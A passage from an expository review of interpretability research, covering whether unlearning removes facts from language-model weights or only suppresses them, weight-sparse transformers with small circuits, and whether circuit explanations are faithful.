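Lee and colleagues found that changes in many places can suppress an answer, and they suggest that no uniquely responsible region may exist. This does not follow for storage, because they had confined the new facts to one region. As with Yavuz's neurons, being able to intervene in several places does not imply that there are several mechanisms.

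Location seems to matter more when the aim is to keep the information from coming back. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) edited facts that three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters had learned about which sport athletes play. Some edits targeted components that causal tracing had identified by their effect on the output. Others targeted the MLP layers that look up the athlete's sport, before later components turn it into an answer. Guo and colleagues then retrained the edited models on the original answers for half of the athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered up to 63% of the forgotten answers after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers.

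The lookup edits also carried over better to multiple-choice questions. After the causal-tracing edits, a simple classifier could still read the original sport from early layers almost perfectly. The classifier result is weaker evidence than the retraining result, because Guo and colleagues had used similar classifiers to choose the lookup layers. The retraining advantage comes from only one of their tasks, since the others were too easy or too hard to relearn under every method.

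In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained personal details of invented people into chosen weights of models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They then measured how well unlearning methods targeted those weights and tested whether the information returned. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect targeting, the best existing method, SimNPO, scored 0.515 for email addresses in the smaller model. An "oracle" method that was told the correct weights scored 0.915, yet SimNPO suppressed the answers almost as well.

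Boglioni and colleagues tested what the models still retained by fine-tuning them on other people's details and then asking about each forgotten person up to 200 times. The oracle method leaked the fewest email addresses, but SimNPO protected phone and driver's licence numbers just as well. The comparison varied both the unlearning objective and which weights were changed. Running the oracle's objective on randomly chosen weights would show how much of its advantage came from the choice of weights alone.

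These results are compatible with those of Lee and colleagues, who measured forgetting and retention but not whether retraining brought the facts back. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that existing unlearning methods barely changed the parameters encoding a concept in naturally trained models and mostly suppressed their use. Directly ablating those parameters removed the knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to attacks. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) sensibly treats evidence about where knowledge is stored as one input when choosing which weights to update.

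The evidence therefore supports using better tests of location when the goal is lasting removal. There is less evidence about the remedy for degeneracy, because none of these studies planted two complete mechanisms and compared removing one with removing both. For sensitive data, Boglioni and colleagues suggest avoiding the problem by confining what a model memorises to chosen parameters during training.

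### Training for smaller circuits

Training can also discourage a network from spreading its computations over many parts. In small logic networks, training on several tasks reduced the number of explanations, but penalising connections was only weakly related to uniqueness. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) went further in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, forcing most weights to be exactly zero and leaving about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models.

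Researchers trained transformers on Python code and extracted circuits for 20 simple tasks. At the same accuracy, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models of similar overall ability. The circuit for closing a string with the correct single or double quotation mark had 12 nodes and 9 edges. Keeping only the circuits preserved performance on the tasks, and removing them from the full models severely damaged it, so a fully separate backup mechanism is unlikely.

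Smaller circuits do not necessarily mean fewer mechanisms, though, and Gao and colleagues did not count mechanisms in sparse or ordinary models. They also had to merge some apparently redundant nodes by hand. They do not expect the method to produce frontier models, because a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of similar ability. Still, sparsity may have benefits beyond smaller circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a much larger fraction of individual weights had understandable roles in sparse models than in ordinary ones.

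Sparse training does not make a weak test reliable. The blog post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reproduced the smaller circuits but also extracted one for a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for the ordinary task of choosing "he" or "she". Some nodes also had different roles in the extracted circuit than in the intact model. The post used zero ablation, whereas Gao and colleagues used mean ablation, which may give more faithful circuits. It attributes the problem to the extraction method and leaves open whether sparse training itself is useful. A commenter recommends ablating random or adversarially chosen subsets of the excluded nodes, so that a circuit cannot depend on one particular combination of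 deletions.

### When several explanations are good enough

Some researchers would not try to choose between explanations that all work. Méloux and colleagues describe this pragmatic position. An explanation has to help people predict or control a network, or make decisions about it, but it need not be the only one that does. They compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions.

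The position has merit. The results of Lee and colleagues suggest that a company may not need to know where the model stores an answer if it only wants to stop its chatbot from giving that answer. Demanding a unique explanation could also be a mistake when the network really contains several mechanisms.

But the comparison with mechanics holds only if the explanations keep agreeing, and circuits that pass the same test often don't. The blog post on sparse circuits describes circuits extracted with 100 random seeds for sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him", referring to Leo. The two names in the extraction data always had opposite genders, so a circuit could match the first name's gender or choose the opposite of the second's. When both names had the same gender, many of the 77 circuits that passed gave almost no probability to the right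 pronoun, while the full model gave it 81%.

Explanations can also make the same predictions on every input but different predictions about interventions. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines a tool that explains a model through learned features, each of which can write directly to several later layers. In a logic network with a known mechanism, the tool could replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations that gave the same outputs. Suppose a network computes B from A and then C from B. An explanation that derives both B and C directly from A will predict C correctly on ordinary inputs, but it will wrongly predict that changing B leaves C unchanged, so relying on it to control C through B would fail.

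A pragmatist can fairly answer that such an explanation was never good enough, because it does not support the control that someone wanted. But this turns the pragmatic standard into a demand for stronger tests, with the inputs and interventions stated in advance. One explanation that met such a demand comes from Gao and colleagues, who concluded that a sparse model computes how deeply lists are nested by averaging a bracket signal over the preceding text. A long list should therefore dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The full model did fail on long lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Other mechanisms that weaken with length could produce the same failures, but the explanation did correctly predict behavior beyond the data used to find it.

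How closely the explanations need to agree depends on what they are used for. A company may accept any explanation that lets it reliably block an answer in a product whose weights stay private. But if it wants to delete someone's personal details from a model that others can download and retrain, it needs to know which weights hold those details, including any second copy.
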